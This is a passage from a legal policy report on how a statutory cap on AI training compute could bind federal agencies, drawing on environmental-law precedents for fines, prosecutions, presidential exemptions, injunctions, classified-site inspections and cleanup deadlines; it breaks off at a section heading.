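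The obvious objection to fining an agency is that nobody responsible for the violation pays. A fine reduces a company's profits, so shareholders notice and managers may lose their jobs. But taxpayers cover an agency's fine, and Congress can replace the money the following year. If the agency pays by cutting its environmental budget, the fine could even cause more pollution.

This objection is strongest when the agency badly wants what it gets from the violation. The Army did not especially want to run a dirty boiler, so a large fine could make repairs look cheaper. A defence agency that believed a new model would give it an advantage over China might willingly pay a $100 million fine to get it, and the congressional committees that supported the programme might willingly reimburse the agency.

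But a budget can only be changed so much during the year, and a commander who loses several million dollars has to cancel something. Siegel (2000), a campaigner on military pollution, predicted that limits on paying fines would make base commanders more likely to resist regulators. The Senate's reaction to the large Fort Wainwright fine also suggests that it worried the Army's supporters, who would have had little reason to fight it if it made no difference.

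A fine can also expose a violation to people who can punish it in other ways. Siegel (1999) reported that a friend at the Defense Department thought section 8149 would change little, because the department already asked Congress to approve fines related to cleanups. The friend saw an advantage in the delay, since headquarters, Congress and the public would "see where we blew it". This was one anonymous official's opinion, but it suggests a plausible reason to require agencies to tell Congress about every AI fine, including those for secret programmes. Agencies could report the secret ones to the intelligence committees.

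These arguments support using fines to deter ordinary negligence, such as late registration or poor record-keeping. For a deliberate run above the cap, taking away the model would probably work better than a fine, because the model is the reason for breaking the law.

### Prosecuting the people responsible

Under RCRA, federal employees owe no civil penalties for acts within their official duties. Federal or state prosecutors can still charge them with crimes under hazardous-waste law, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison. The agency itself is immune from prosecution.

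William Dee, Robert Lentz and Carl Gepp were civilian managers in the Army's chemical weapons programme at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. A jury convicted them of illegally storing or disposing of hazardous waste, and they argued on appeal that they shared the federal government's immunity. In *United States v. Dee* (1990), the Fourth Circuit held that the government's immunity did not protect individual employees who committed crimes.

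The managers also said they had not known that RCRA made their conduct a crime. The court held that this was no defence if they knew the chemicals were hazardous. The trial judge sentenced each of them to probation and community service rather than prison.

In *Dee*, RCRA's definition of "person" did not yet include federal agencies, but the court readily applied it to the employees as individuals. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a cap that says only "no person may" binds a government scientist even if it doesn't bind the scientist's agency. The defence would answer that RCRA separately required the Army to comply, whereas an agency outside the cap could lawfully order the run. A drafter should settle the question in the statute so that employees don't have to find out at trial.

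In 1992 Congress also considered who should pay employees' legal bills. The Senate wanted to let agencies provide lawyers for employees in state criminal cases and reimburse employees whom federal prosecutors investigated but never indicted. An employee who was indicted and then acquitted would not have been reimbursed. Congress dropped the provision from the final Act, relying on existing Justice Department rules for state cases and urging the department to adopt new ones for federal cases.

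### Penalties for breaking an AI cap

The Sanders–Casar bill's main penalties are dissolution for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Only Congress can abolish an agency that Congress created, so a statute would have to authorise substitutes for dissolution. The closest substitutes are an order to delete the model, a ban on large training runs for some years, and the transfer of the cluster to another agency.

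A company that runs a laboratory can still be prosecuted. Rockwell, which operated the Rocky Flats weapons plant for the Energy Department, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The department owned the plant but was not charged.

Prison terms apply to government employees unchanged, and they avoid the main weakness of fines because the Treasury cannot serve an employee's sentence. They also give staff a reason to refuse an unlawful order. An oversized run needs many skilled engineers, most of whom could easily find other work, and a few refusals might delay it or alert a regulator. Even before any conviction, a judge can jail an official who defies an order to stop and keep them there until they obey.

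Relying on personal liability could put the wrong people on trial. Prosecutors can most easily prove what the engineers did, but an engineer who works on one part of a run may not know its total compute. The officials who approved the run may have left no record. The threat of twenty years in prison over a disputed compute count would also frighten away careful people whom the government needs, including those who might have reported a problem. A fairer rule would require a named senior official to approve every large run in writing, and would reserve prison for people who knew the run would exceed the cap.

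The president's influence over federal prosecutions is a more serious weakness. If the White House wanted the run, the Attorney General could decline to bring charges, or issue a legal opinion beforehand that the cap did not apply. Employees who relied on that opinion would have a strong defence. The president could also pardon them. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, and that immunity would probably cover an order to the military to train a model.

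State prosecutors could avoid some of these problems, because a president cannot pardon state crimes. But federal officials can usually move a state prosecution to federal court and claim immunity if federal law authorised what they did. RCRA expressly subjects them to state criminal penalties, and an AI statute would need to do so just as clearly. It would also need to preserve some state criminal law on AI training, which current proposals to limit state AI laws might remove.

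Congress could create a different kind of personal risk for officials by applying Stevens's method to the training run. A spending law could bar agencies from using any funds to train a model above the cap. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. Officials who violate it can be suspended or dismissed, and those who do so deliberately can be imprisoned for up to two years. Prosecutions are almost unheard of, but the agency must report every violation to Congress. The ban would need to be permanent, since restrictions in annual spending laws normally expire when the funding does.

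## National security exemptions and how presidents have used them

A president may be able to lawfully let an agency exceed a training cap. Most pollution statutes let the president exempt a federal site from their rules, and Congress would probably include a similar power in an AI statute. Agencies also benefit from permanent exclusions, which keep a whole subject, such as nuclear material, outside a statute, and from judges' reluctance to stop military work even when it breaks the law. A president has to sign an exemption and usually has to report it to Congress, whereas an exclusion applies automatically.

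### What the exemption clauses allow

RCRA lets the president exempt an executive-branch waste facility from a requirement if the exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Under OpenJurist's *42 USC 6961*, an exemption lasts at most a year, but the president can renew it by making a new determination. The president must report exemptions to Congress each January. A shortage of money is a valid reason for an exemption only if the president asked Congress for the funds and Congress refused.

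These terms differ across the other pollution laws. The table draws partly on a comparison in GAO's *Military Training* (2008) and adds the Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulates industrial chemicals.

| Statute | What the president must find | Longest period | Notice to Congress | Special terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA, section 6001 | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January | Executive-branch waste facilities only |
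| Clean Air Act, section 118 | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January | Does not reach standards for new pollution sources; separate power to exempt military equipment |
| Clean Air Act, section 112 | Technology "not available", and national security | Two years, renewable | For each exemption | Toxic air pollutants only; covers private plants |
| Clean Water Act, section 313 | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January | Does not reach standards for new sources or toxic discharges; separate power to exempt military equipment |
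| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1447 | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January | A separate clause for land around public wells has no time limit or report |
| Superfund law, section 120 | Necessary to protect national security | One year, renewable | Within 30 days, with reasons | Defense and Energy Department sites only |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 22 | Necessary for national defence | No limit | Only if EPA keeps the waiver out of the public record | EPA must grant the waiver if the president requests it |

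The toxic-substances clause handles secrecy best. EPA must keep a written record of the reasons for a waiver, and a judge can read it in private. EPA normally publishes a notice of the waiver, but if publication would itself harm national defence, it notifies the armed services committees instead. The clause's weakness is that it sets no time limit on waivers.

The air and water clauses bar the president from granting exemptions from a few rules. A training cap could likewise let the president lift the compute limit but not the duty to protect a finished model from theft.

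Both clauses also let the president issue regulations exempting whole categories of military equipment that are "uniquely military in nature". The president has to reconsider these regulations only every three years. The phrase "uniquely military" clearly covers a tank, but it would cause repeated disputes over AI, because a general-purpose model that plans military logistics can also write software for a shop.

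### Refugees, secret waste and fighter jets

"Paramount interest" can mean more than national security. In 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a military base in Puerto Rico, from RCRA and other environmental laws so that the government could house Cuban and Haitian refugees there. President Reagan renewed the exemption in 1981. An early House report on RCRA had used the phrase "national security interests", but the final statute did not. A drafter who wants to limit an exemption to national security should therefore use those words.

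The best-known exemption concerns a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly called Area 51. In the 1990s, former workers there sued under RCRA, claiming that open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them. They accused the Air Force of breaking the waste rules in one suit and EPA of failing to inspect the site in another. The Ninth Circuit decided both cases in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

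The Air Force had no exemption when the workers sued and relied instead on the state secrets privilege, a judge-made rule that lets the head of a department withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the privilege for ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". Some of this information was harmless by itself, but the Air Force argued that an adversary could piece it together like a mosaic.

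The judges accepted the claim after reading secret declarations that the workers' lawyers could not see. The workers then could not prove that the site had ever held hazardous waste, which every part of their case required, so the appeals court dismissed their suit against the Air Force.

The suit against EPA achieved more. After it began, EPA inspected the site and signed an agreement with the Air Force about future compliance. The trial judge then ruled that EPA had to publish its findings, because RCRA made no exception for classified information and left it to the president to grant one. The judge gave EPA time to ask for an exemption, and President Clinton signed one in September 1995.

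Clinton's exemption lifted only the duty to disclose classified information to unauthorised people, so the Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully. The workers objected that this let anyone with the power to classify a document extend the exemption to it. The appeals court answered that because the president may lift all of RCRA's requirements at a site, he may also lift just one.

The judges disagreed about whether the Air Force should have needed an exemption. The majority held that the privilege and the exemption serve different purposes, since the privilege keeps evidence out of court and the exemption removes a legal duty. Judge A. Wallace Tashima thought both existed to keep secrets. Congress had made the president personally responsible for granting an exemption, limited it to a year and required a report to Congress. After this ruling, Tashima wrote, any department head could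 withhold the same information indefinitely without telling Congress.

Tashima's reading fits the statute's design better, but the majority was right that a site without an exemption may still have particular secrets a court should protect. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case*, 1998).

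Clinton and then George W. Bush renewed the exemption every year through 2003. Bush's September 2003 determination, published in the Federal Register as *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force’s Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada* (2003), still cited the workers' two lawsuits. GAO found that the exemption lapsed in September 2004 and that nobody had renewed it by March 2008. The lapse probably would not have helped anyone who sued later, because the privilege has no expiry date.

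An agency could invoke the same privilege if sued for exceeding a training cap. To prove that a run went over the limit, a plaintiff would need to know how many chips the agency used and for how long, and the agency could call both figures secret. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a surveillance law with its own procedure for secret evidence did not displace the privilege, partly because the law did not mention the privilege. An AI statute should therefore name it explicitly. The statute could let a judge privately calculate the total compute from classified records, and forbid dismissal of the whole case unless the president has signed an exemption.

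A president can also use an exemption to end a lawsuit that is going badly for the government. In 2023 a conservation group, the Oregon Natural Desert Association, sued the Air Force over flares and chaff, the metal-coated fibres that jets release to confuse radar. The group said metals from both were reaching rivers without a Clean Water Act permit. In August 2025 a judge let the claim proceed, according to Mealey's *Oregon Federal Judge Says Group Can Pursue Wildlands CWA Suit* (2025).

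On 20 April 2026, President Trump's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) exempted training flights across Idaho, Oregon and Nevada for a year. It named the lawsuit and stated that the Air Force might not have needed a permit anyway. In *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert*, Ehrlich (2026) quoted law professor Craig Johnston as saying the suit was now "almost impossible to win". The group dropped it within weeks.

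The government had a real security argument. In *Challenge Dropped to Air Force’s Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon* (2026), the Justice Department noted that pilots use chaff and flares to practise escaping missiles, and the country was two months into a war with Iran. But the Air Force had trained there for decades, and the determination did not explain why it needed an exemption now. Ehrlich reported that presidents had used this power fewer than a dozen times in modern history.

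### The 2025 proclamations for private plants

The Clean Air Act's exemption clause for toxic pollutants has stricter conditions than "paramount interest", but they did not prevent wide use. The president must determine that the technology to meet a standard is unavailable and that an exemption serves national security. No president had used the clause before 2025, when President Trump issued seven proclamations exempting about 180 plants in six industries, according to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*. The exemptions covered a third of the country's coal-fired power plants and every coke oven.

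The coal proclamation, in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Energy* (2025), exempted plants from a stricter rule on mercury and other toxic emissions until July 2029, though they still had to meet the older limits. The president reasoned that the new rule could close many coal plants, which would threaten the electricity supply and so weaken national security. Almost any large industry could make a similar argument.

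*Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (Just Security, 2026), by an NRDC lawyer who is challenging the exemptions, reports that companies could apply by emailing EPA. Some coal plants received exemptions because the technology to meet the new standard was supposedly unavailable, even though they had already reported emissions low enough to meet it. In October 2025 EPA concluded that coke ovens would have no significant immediate trouble complying with their rule, but six weeks later the president determined that the necessary technology did not exist.

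The lawyer is not a neutral source, but the contradiction with EPA's own finding is hard to dismiss. The Justice Department has not had to explain it, because it argues that courts cannot review the president's determinations. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) gives that argument some support. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to review a president's decision to close a naval shipyard, because the statute left the choice to the president. The challengers answer that Congress set conditions here and that courts must enforce them. They had five lawsuits pending in August 2026.

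A finding of "paramount interest" is mostly a matter of judgment, and Tashima doubted that any court would second-guess it. Whether a technology exists is a question of fact, but if courts refuse to check even that, adding factual conditions to an exemption achieves little. An AI statute should state that courts may review whether the president has met each condition, and should name who can sue.

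The government has already argued that national security should protect a private AI cluster from pollution law. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's xAI, claiming that dozens of gas turbines powering its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis lack Clean Air Act permits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. xAI says the turbines are temporary mobile units that don't need permits, and Mississippi's environmental regulator agrees.

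In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds, as Kolodny (2026) reported in *DOJ assists Musk’s xAI in NAACP air pollution suit*. None of the Act's security exemptions obviously applied, because the company was private and the missing permits did not concern toxic air standards. In October a judge ruled against the administration, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). A training cap should make a presidential exemption the only way to excuse a training run on security grounds, so that the government cannot ask a judge to excuse one without the president's signature.

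### Subjects that Congress left out

RCRA does not apply to "source, special nuclear, or byproduct material", which includes uranium, plutonium and much of the radioactive material that reactors produce. The Atomic Energy Act governs these materials. The exclusion is part of RCRA's definition of waste, and *LEAF v. Hodel* left it in place. Chemicals mixed with nuclear material are still hazardous waste, as a federal court held in the Rocky Flats case.

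Courts can also find an exclusion that the statute's text does not contain. The Clean Water Act lists "radioactive materials" as a pollutant, but in *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), the Supreme Court held that these words did not cover material regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. It relied on the drafting history, which showed that Congress had not meant to change who controlled nuclear material. In 1977, Congress avoided this problem in the Clean Air Act by naming all three kinds of nuclear material in the definition of a pollutant.

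Congress mostly delayed regulation of munitions and ships instead of ruling it out. The 1992 Act told EPA to decide when military munitions become hazardous waste. Under EPA's 1997 rule, a shell fired on a training range is not waste while it lies where it landed, but it can become waste once someone removes it. GAO reported that EPA had never made the military clean up an active range unless contamination was spreading beyond it.

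Hazardous waste on a naval ship is exempt from RCRA's rules on storage, inspection and record-keeping until the crew transfers it to shore. The rules also start to apply if the waste stays aboard for more than 90 days after the ship leaves service. The exemption makes sense for a ship at sea because an inspector can examine the waste when it reaches port.

A training cap would fail if it applied only once a model left a classified network, because the agency would already have finished the run that the cap was supposed to prevent. An exclusion for "national security systems" would be worse, because the agency itself would decide which models qualified and would not have to tell anyone.

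### When judges refuse to stop a violation

*Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) arose because the Navy was dropping bombs into the sea during training at Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico, without the permit the Clean Water Act required. The trial judge told the Navy to apply for one but let the training continue, since the bombs had caused no appreciable environmental harm. An appeals court thought the judge had to stop the bombing and that the Navy could ask the president for an exemption.

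The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Justice White wrote that judges need not issue an injunction for every violation, and that the exemption clause did not remove this discretion. If the Navy got its permit, it would not need an exemption. Justice Stevens dissented alone.

The result might have been different under a stricter statute. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court had stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority from completing an almost finished dam because it would destroy the habitat of a small endangered fish. The Endangered Species Act flatly forbade that harm, and the Court concluded that only an injunction could enforce the ban. In *Romero-Barcelo*, by contrast, the trial judge could secure compliance by ordering the Navy to seek a permit.

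The later dispute over naval sonar involved both an exemption and judicial restraint. Environmental groups believed the Navy's sonar injured whales and dolphins. In 2006 and 2007 the Defense Department exempted major sonar exercises from the Marine Mammal Protection Act, first for six months and then for two years. The exemptions required the Navy to take measures it had worked out with the federal fisheries agency, such as posting lookouts.

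These exemptions did not cover other laws. On 3 January 2008 a federal judge found that planned exercises off southern California violated a coastal protection law and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects first. The judge restricted the exercises. Less than two weeks later President Bush exempted them from the coastal law, whose exemption clause applies only after an agency has lost in court.

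The National Environmental Policy Act has no presidential exemption, so a White House council approved emergency procedures instead. The judge found no emergency and kept the restrictions. The judge also doubted that the president's exemption was constitutional but did not rule on the question. An appeals court upheld the restrictions that February, as GAO recounts.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged. They required ships to turn off sonar if a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce sonar power in certain sea conditions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that plaintiffs must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Even if the plaintiffs had shown that harm was likely, he concluded, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. He wrote that where the public interest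 lay "does not strike us as a close question". The Court did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

*Winter* would be a serious obstacle for anyone suing to stop a military AI training run. The uncertainty that makes standing difficult would also make it hard to show that harm was likely. The Pentagon would argue that delay would help China. A judge might agree that the run was unlawful and still let it finish. *Hill* suggests that Congress could solve this by declaring that any run above the cap causes irreparable harm and requiring courts to stop it unless the president has granted an exemption.

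### Whether the military needed wider exemptions

In 2002 the Defense Department asked Congress to loosen six environmental laws for military training. Most of these laws already allowed exemptions, but the department said the process was too slow. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), it trained at hundreds of sites and did not want to justify each exercise separately. It also said the time limits on exemptions did not suit training that recurred every year. Congress changed the laws on migratory birds, endangered species and marine mammals, but repeatedly rejected changes to the Clean Air Act, RCRA and the Superfund law.

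GAO visited 17 training sites to see whether the department needed the rest. It found some restrictions on training. Marines at Camp Pendleton in California planted flags to represent foxholes because they could not dig on parts of the beach, and trainers at other bases told soldiers to pretend that protected land was a minefield. But data on combat units did not show that environmental law had made them less ready to fight.

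The Defense Department could not name any case in which the Clean Air Act had kept troops or equipment out of an area with poor air quality, or any private RCRA lawsuit that had affected training on an active range. It had seldom asked for the exemptions already available, and had received every one it requested. GAO concluded that the department had not made a "sound business case" for more exemptions.

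The department partly agreed and promised to justify any future request, but insisted it had already explained the risks as far as feasible. It also objected to GAO's use of the word "exemptions" for changes it regarded as clarifications of the law.

GAO's evidence was limited because the 17 sites were not a representative sample and the military's reporting system did not consistently record how environmental rules affected training ranges. The department also worried about future lawsuits, which past data could not rule out, and the Oregon case later showed that they could happen. Still, an agency that asks for a permanent exemption should be able to give at least one example of why a temporary one would not work.

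The department's complaint about paperwork would be weak if applied to a training cap, because few agencies would attempt even one training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, while the military runs thousands of exercises. Presidents can approve covert operations individually, and they could approve training runs the same way.

### Designing an exemption for AI training

RCRA's one-year limit on exemptions works because pollution duties continue. The waste rules applied to Groom Lake every year, so presidents had to keep renewing its exemption. A training run can finish within weeks, so a single one-year exemption could free an agency from the cap for the entire run without a renewal. If the president signed it in February, Congress might not hear about it until the following January. Even a notice within 30 days, as Superfund requires, could arrive after the run had finished.

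A site exemption like RCRA's would exempt every run on the cluster, including runs with no security purpose, and would give other agencies a reason to move their projects there. A subject exemption, such as one for "cyber defence", would have the same problem as an exclusion, because one general-purpose model can serve hundreds of purposes.

An exemption for a single training run would be much narrower. The president could name the agency, the cluster, the purpose, the maximum compute and the end date. The exemption would expire when the run ended, and the agency would need a new exemption to train the model further. An agency might still describe several runs as stages of one project, so the compute limit should apply to all of them together.

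The law on covert action is a better guide to timing than pollution law. The president must approve a covert operation in writing beforehand, though in an emergency the written approval can follow within 48 hours of the decision. The president cannot approve an operation that has already happened, and the intelligence committees normally learn about it before it begins. A training cap could copy these rules but drop the emergency exception, requiring written approval before every run. Large runs take long enough to prepare that a president should rarely need to approve one in a hurry.

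An exemption should also leave most other rules in place. Clinton lifted only the disclosure rules at Groom Lake, and the Navy still had to post lookouts while it used sonar. An agency with permission to exceed the cap could still be required to report the run to cleared officials, test the model for dangerous abilities and guard it against theft.

The security case for keeping some exemption is fairly strong. If an enemy used a powerful model to attack American power grids or hospitals, the government might need a better model to defend them, and Congress might not be able to amend the law in time.

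A lawful exemption might make the cap more effective. Without one, a president who believed a run was essential could claim a constitutional power to ignore the cap, or ask government lawyers to secretly interpret it as not applying. Judges might also read the cap narrowly to avoid blocking a defence project. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and several justices stressed that Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes. A president who bypassed an express exemption clause would be in a similarly weak legal position.

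The case for an exemption depends heavily on why Congress wanted the cap. If the main danger is that criminals or hostile states could misuse a powerful model, exempting a well-guarded military laboratory may be reasonable. But if the danger is that nobody could control the model, it matters much less who owns it, and a military purpose could make an accident worse. Other countries would also be less willing to limit their own training if the president could waive the U.S. limit. A drafter worried about loss of control could therefore set a second, higher limit that the president cannot waive.

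## Inspecting secret sites and setting deadlines agencies can meet

An agency has little reason to ask the president for an exemption from a training cap if nobody can tell that it has exceeded the cap. The cap therefore needs inspectors who can enter secret sites. It also needs deadlines that agencies can meet, because fining an agency for something it cannot yet fix achieves little. Congress had to deal with both problems at the nuclear weapons plants.

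### The yearly inspection

RCRA's inspection section, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, lets EPA and authorised states enter any place that handles hazardous waste, take samples and copy records. Private treatment, storage and disposal sites must be thoroughly inspected at least every two years, and federal ones every year.

The 1992 Act strengthened the duty to inspect federal sites every year. Previously, a state with its own hazardous-waste programme could inspect a site in EPA's place. Congress assigned the yearly inspections to EPA and added that a state "also may" inspect to enforce its own rules. The agency that owns or operates the site must repay EPA's costs. Congress also required a full evaluation of groundwater monitoring at EPA's first inspection, unless the site had undergone such an evaluation in the past year.

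In notes published with the White House's *Federal Facility Compliance Act* (1992), EPA asked whether states could still inspect in its place and how agencies would reimburse it. State inspections do still count, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Continues to Fail to Meet Inspection Requirements for Hazardous Waste* (2022).

The inspector general, EPA's internal watchdog, checked the records of 114 federal sites for fiscal years 2015 to 2021. EPA and the states had carried out 86% of the required inspections, but only 53% of the sites had one every year. Twelve sites had fewer than five inspections in seven years, and one had none. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Without the last two years, 92% of the required inspections were carried out and 81% of the sites had one every year.

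EPA cited shrinking budgets and staff, and said that almost no other enforcement programme inspects so often. The inspector general blamed EPA's priorities, because EPA and the states carried out more than 10,000 hazardous-waste inspections a year and could have done the mandatory ones first. The repayment rule should have eased the budget problem at federal sites, but EPA still needed enough inspectors.

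Yearly visits would be too rare to enforce a training cap, because an agency could start and finish a twelve-day run between them. The regulator would need continuous records or permanent staff on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants, and the regulator could do the same at the few government clusters large enough to break the cap.

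### Clearances and classified findings

EPA inspectors enter ordinary federal sites by showing their credentials. EPA's *Monitoring Federal Facility Compliance* tells them not to sign liability waivers or accept any condition that limits the inspection. Classified military, intelligence and nuclear sites can set special access rules, and EPA's policy is to follow those rules as far as possible. Inspectors there may need a security clearance.

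EPA staff get their clearances through an office at EPA headquarters. State inspectors must first contact the federal agency they want to inspect, so that agency may be able to delay the inspection. If it causes "inordinate delays", EPA advises inspectors to ask a supervisor or lawyer for help. EPA says protecting secret information has not harmed its work so far, but it inspected Groom Lake only after former workers sued.

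A statute that sets a training cap should require the regulator to keep a group of cleared inspectors ready, including some from any state with enforcement powers. Access to classified information requires a "need to know" as well as a clearance, and the agency holding the information normally decides who has that need. The statute should therefore say that an inspector checking compliance with the cap has it. The regulator may also have to hire outside chip specialists. EPA already lets trained contractors with federal credentials inspect federal sites.

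RCRA makes inspection records public, except for confidential material such as trade secrets. The inspection section does not mention classified information. In practice, EPA keeps classified findings under the rules of the agency that classified them, which gives that agency considerable control over what the public learns. Congress has better access, because EPA must give any authorised committee all the information it has obtained under RCRA if the committee asks in writing.

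An AI regulator could write two reports after each inspection. The public report would record the date, whether the inspector saw everything requested, and whether the agency had complied. The classified report would contain the chip counts and calculations, and would go automatically to the relevant committees so that they would not have to know what to ask for.

### What an inspector would need to see

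An inspector can calculate the most computation a cluster could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time they ran. An Nvidia H100 chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so a cluster with fewer than about 3,000 of them could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, even running nonstop. About 1,600 could reach it using faster, less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so the regulator should assume the fastest arithmetic the chips support.

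For a small cluster, an inspector could therefore rule out a violation within the past year just by counting chips and checking purchase records for any that the agency had moved elsewhere. The first inspection should count every chip to give later inspectors a baseline.

For a larger cluster, the inspector would need job logs, which record how many chips each task used and for how long. An agency could replace the names of secret projects with codes before handing over the logs. If the largest task was far below the cap and all the tasks together could not have reached it, the inspector would not need to know what any of them did.

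Inspectors could check the logs against electricity use. At up to 700 watts each, 250,000 H100s would draw as much as 175 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the meter showed heavy power use while the logs listed the chips as idle, inspectors would have good reason to look further. The power company's readings would be harder for an agency to alter than the agency's logs. If an agency rented chips, inspectors could check the logs against the cloud company's bills.

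None of these records proves that a busy cluster was training a model. Thousands of analysts using a finished model could also use a lot of compute, and a cap on training would allow that. Training often draws electricity more steadily, but an agency could run other work alongside it to hide the pattern. Capped work is even harder to tell from permitted work if the cap counts compute used to generate training data, because generating data looks much like ordinary use of a model.

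An agency could also split one run into many smaller tasks. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can resume from the latest one. Agencies could record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, for the checkpoint at the start and end of each task. Matching codes would link two tasks to the same model without revealing its contents. But a trivial change to the file would produce a different code, so the method would catch careless agencies more reliably than dishonest ones.

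A cleared inspector would then have to examine the checkpoints, the training code and the staff's instructions. The statute should give inspectors the right to do this from the start but let them begin with less intrusive checks. Most visits might end without inspectors seeing the secret material, which would make the arrangement easier for the Pentagon to accept.

### Waste that nobody could lawfully keep

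In 1992, the Energy Department had no way to comply with RCRA for some of its waste. Its weapons plants had produced mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. McMichael (2010), in *RCRA's Statutory and Regulatory Framework*, explains that in 1984 Congress banned burying hazardous waste unless the owner first treated it to EPA's standards or showed that it would not spread. RCRA also prohibited storing such waste except to accumulate enough for proper treatment or disposal.

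The department had no suitable treatment plant for much of the mixed waste, and no treatment technology existed for some of it. It could not bury the waste, and every further day of storage broke the law. Once the 1992 Act allowed fines for past violations, states could have fined the department daily for a problem it could not solve that year.

Congress first delayed those fines for three years. According to EPA's notes, the department had said that three years were "necessary and adequate" to develop treatment. The delay applied only to the ban on storage, and only if the agency followed every other rule for handling the waste, so a state could still fine it for a leaking drum. The delay did not cover waste already subject to an agreement, permit or order.

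The department then had 180 days to give EPA and the affected states' governors a national inventory of its mixed waste. It had to list the amount of each type at each site, estimate how much more it would produce over the next five years, and say whether it had tested the waste or was relying on knowledge of how the plant made it. A second inventory covered treatment capacity, and the department had to give a reason for leaving any existing treatment unit out of its capacity estimate. EPA and the states had 90 days to comment.

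Each site then needed a treatment plan. If a treatment existed, the plan had to set dates for permit applications, contracts, construction, testing and operation. If none existed, it had to set a schedule for developing one and identify the funding needed. If the state had the necessary legal powers, it reviewed the plan; otherwise EPA did. The reviewer had to make the plan public and approve, change or reject it within six months.

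After approving a plan, the state or EPA issued an order requiring the Energy Department to follow it. When the three years ended in October 1995, other agencies could be fined for storing mixed waste. The Energy Department remained protected only while it complied with both the plan and the order. If it missed a deadline, it could be fined for storing the waste as well as for the delay.

This bargain was sensible because it gave the department time to build what it lacked and gave the states a detailed timetable they could enforce. But the protection had no end date, so its value depended on how firmly regulators held the department to its plans.

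### Hanford's moving deadlines

A site did not need a new plan if its state had already signed an agreement governing treatment of the site's mixed waste. The former plutonium site at Hanford had been covered since 1989 by such an agreement with Washington State and EPA, usually called the Tri-Party Agreement. The largest task under the agreement is to treat about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks.

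The plan for much of this waste is to turn it into glass. Work on the treatment plant began in 2002, according to Cary's *Delays at multi-billion first-of-kind Eastern WA radioactive waste plant*. Washington sued in 2008, and the dispute led to a consent decree in 2010, a settlement that a court can enforce. The deadline for showing that the plant could treat the less radioactive waste was December 2023, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington moved it to August 2025 after pandemic delays, according to its *Order Modifying Amended Consent Decree* (2025). In July 2025, the court added another 75 days at both sides' request.

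The department met the new deadline of 15 October 2025. A year later, the plant had treated 250,000 gallons, according to The Daily Chronicle's *1 year later, Eastern Washington state plant ramps up radioactive waste treatment* (2026). That was less than half a per cent of the waste in the tanks.

Changing a date in the Tri-Party Agreement can be easier because it does not always require a judge. In January 2025 the three agencies finished revising the tank-waste deadlines after talks that began in 2020. One deadline gave the Energy Department until the end of 2025 to decide where to turn some of the waste into grout, a cement-like solid, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *State of Washington, federal agencies finalize agreement on future of tank waste* (2025).

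That December, the department and the state moved the decision to July 2026 under a clause that allows an extension for any event both sides agree is "good cause". The last signature on the extension form, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Extend Due Date of Interim Milestone M-062-64 in TPA Action Plan* (2025), is dated two days before the deadline.

GAO's *DOE Should Take Actions to Improve Oversight of Cleanup Milestones* (2019) found the same practice at the four sites it studied, including Hanford. Managers renegotiated dates before missing them, and the department did not track the original dates, so it could report a project as on schedule after years of delay. The department had also never analysed the reasons for delays across its sites, which made the new dates more likely to slip too.

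The latest change covers soil, groundwater and old buildings outside the tank areas. In spring 2026 the three agencies replaced several older sets of deadlines with a single series. They will meet every year to match the near-term enforceable dates to "available funding and program needs", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New Approach Yields Fresh Start for Hanford Cleanup Planning* (2026). The department finished the first task, demolishing an exhaust stack, several months early.

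Matching deadlines to funding makes them easier to meet but also gives whoever writes the budget more control over the pace. The Washington State Department of Ecology (2026) estimated that Hanford needed $6.15 billion in fiscal 2026 to meet its legal duties. Congress provided a record $3.35 billion.

Washington State had good reasons to be flexible. A fine would not have made an untested plant work sooner, and the state won concessions in the 2025 agreement, including a commitment to send some of the treated waste out of state. But the current timetable makes it hard to see how late the cleanup is.

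### How much time a training cap should allow

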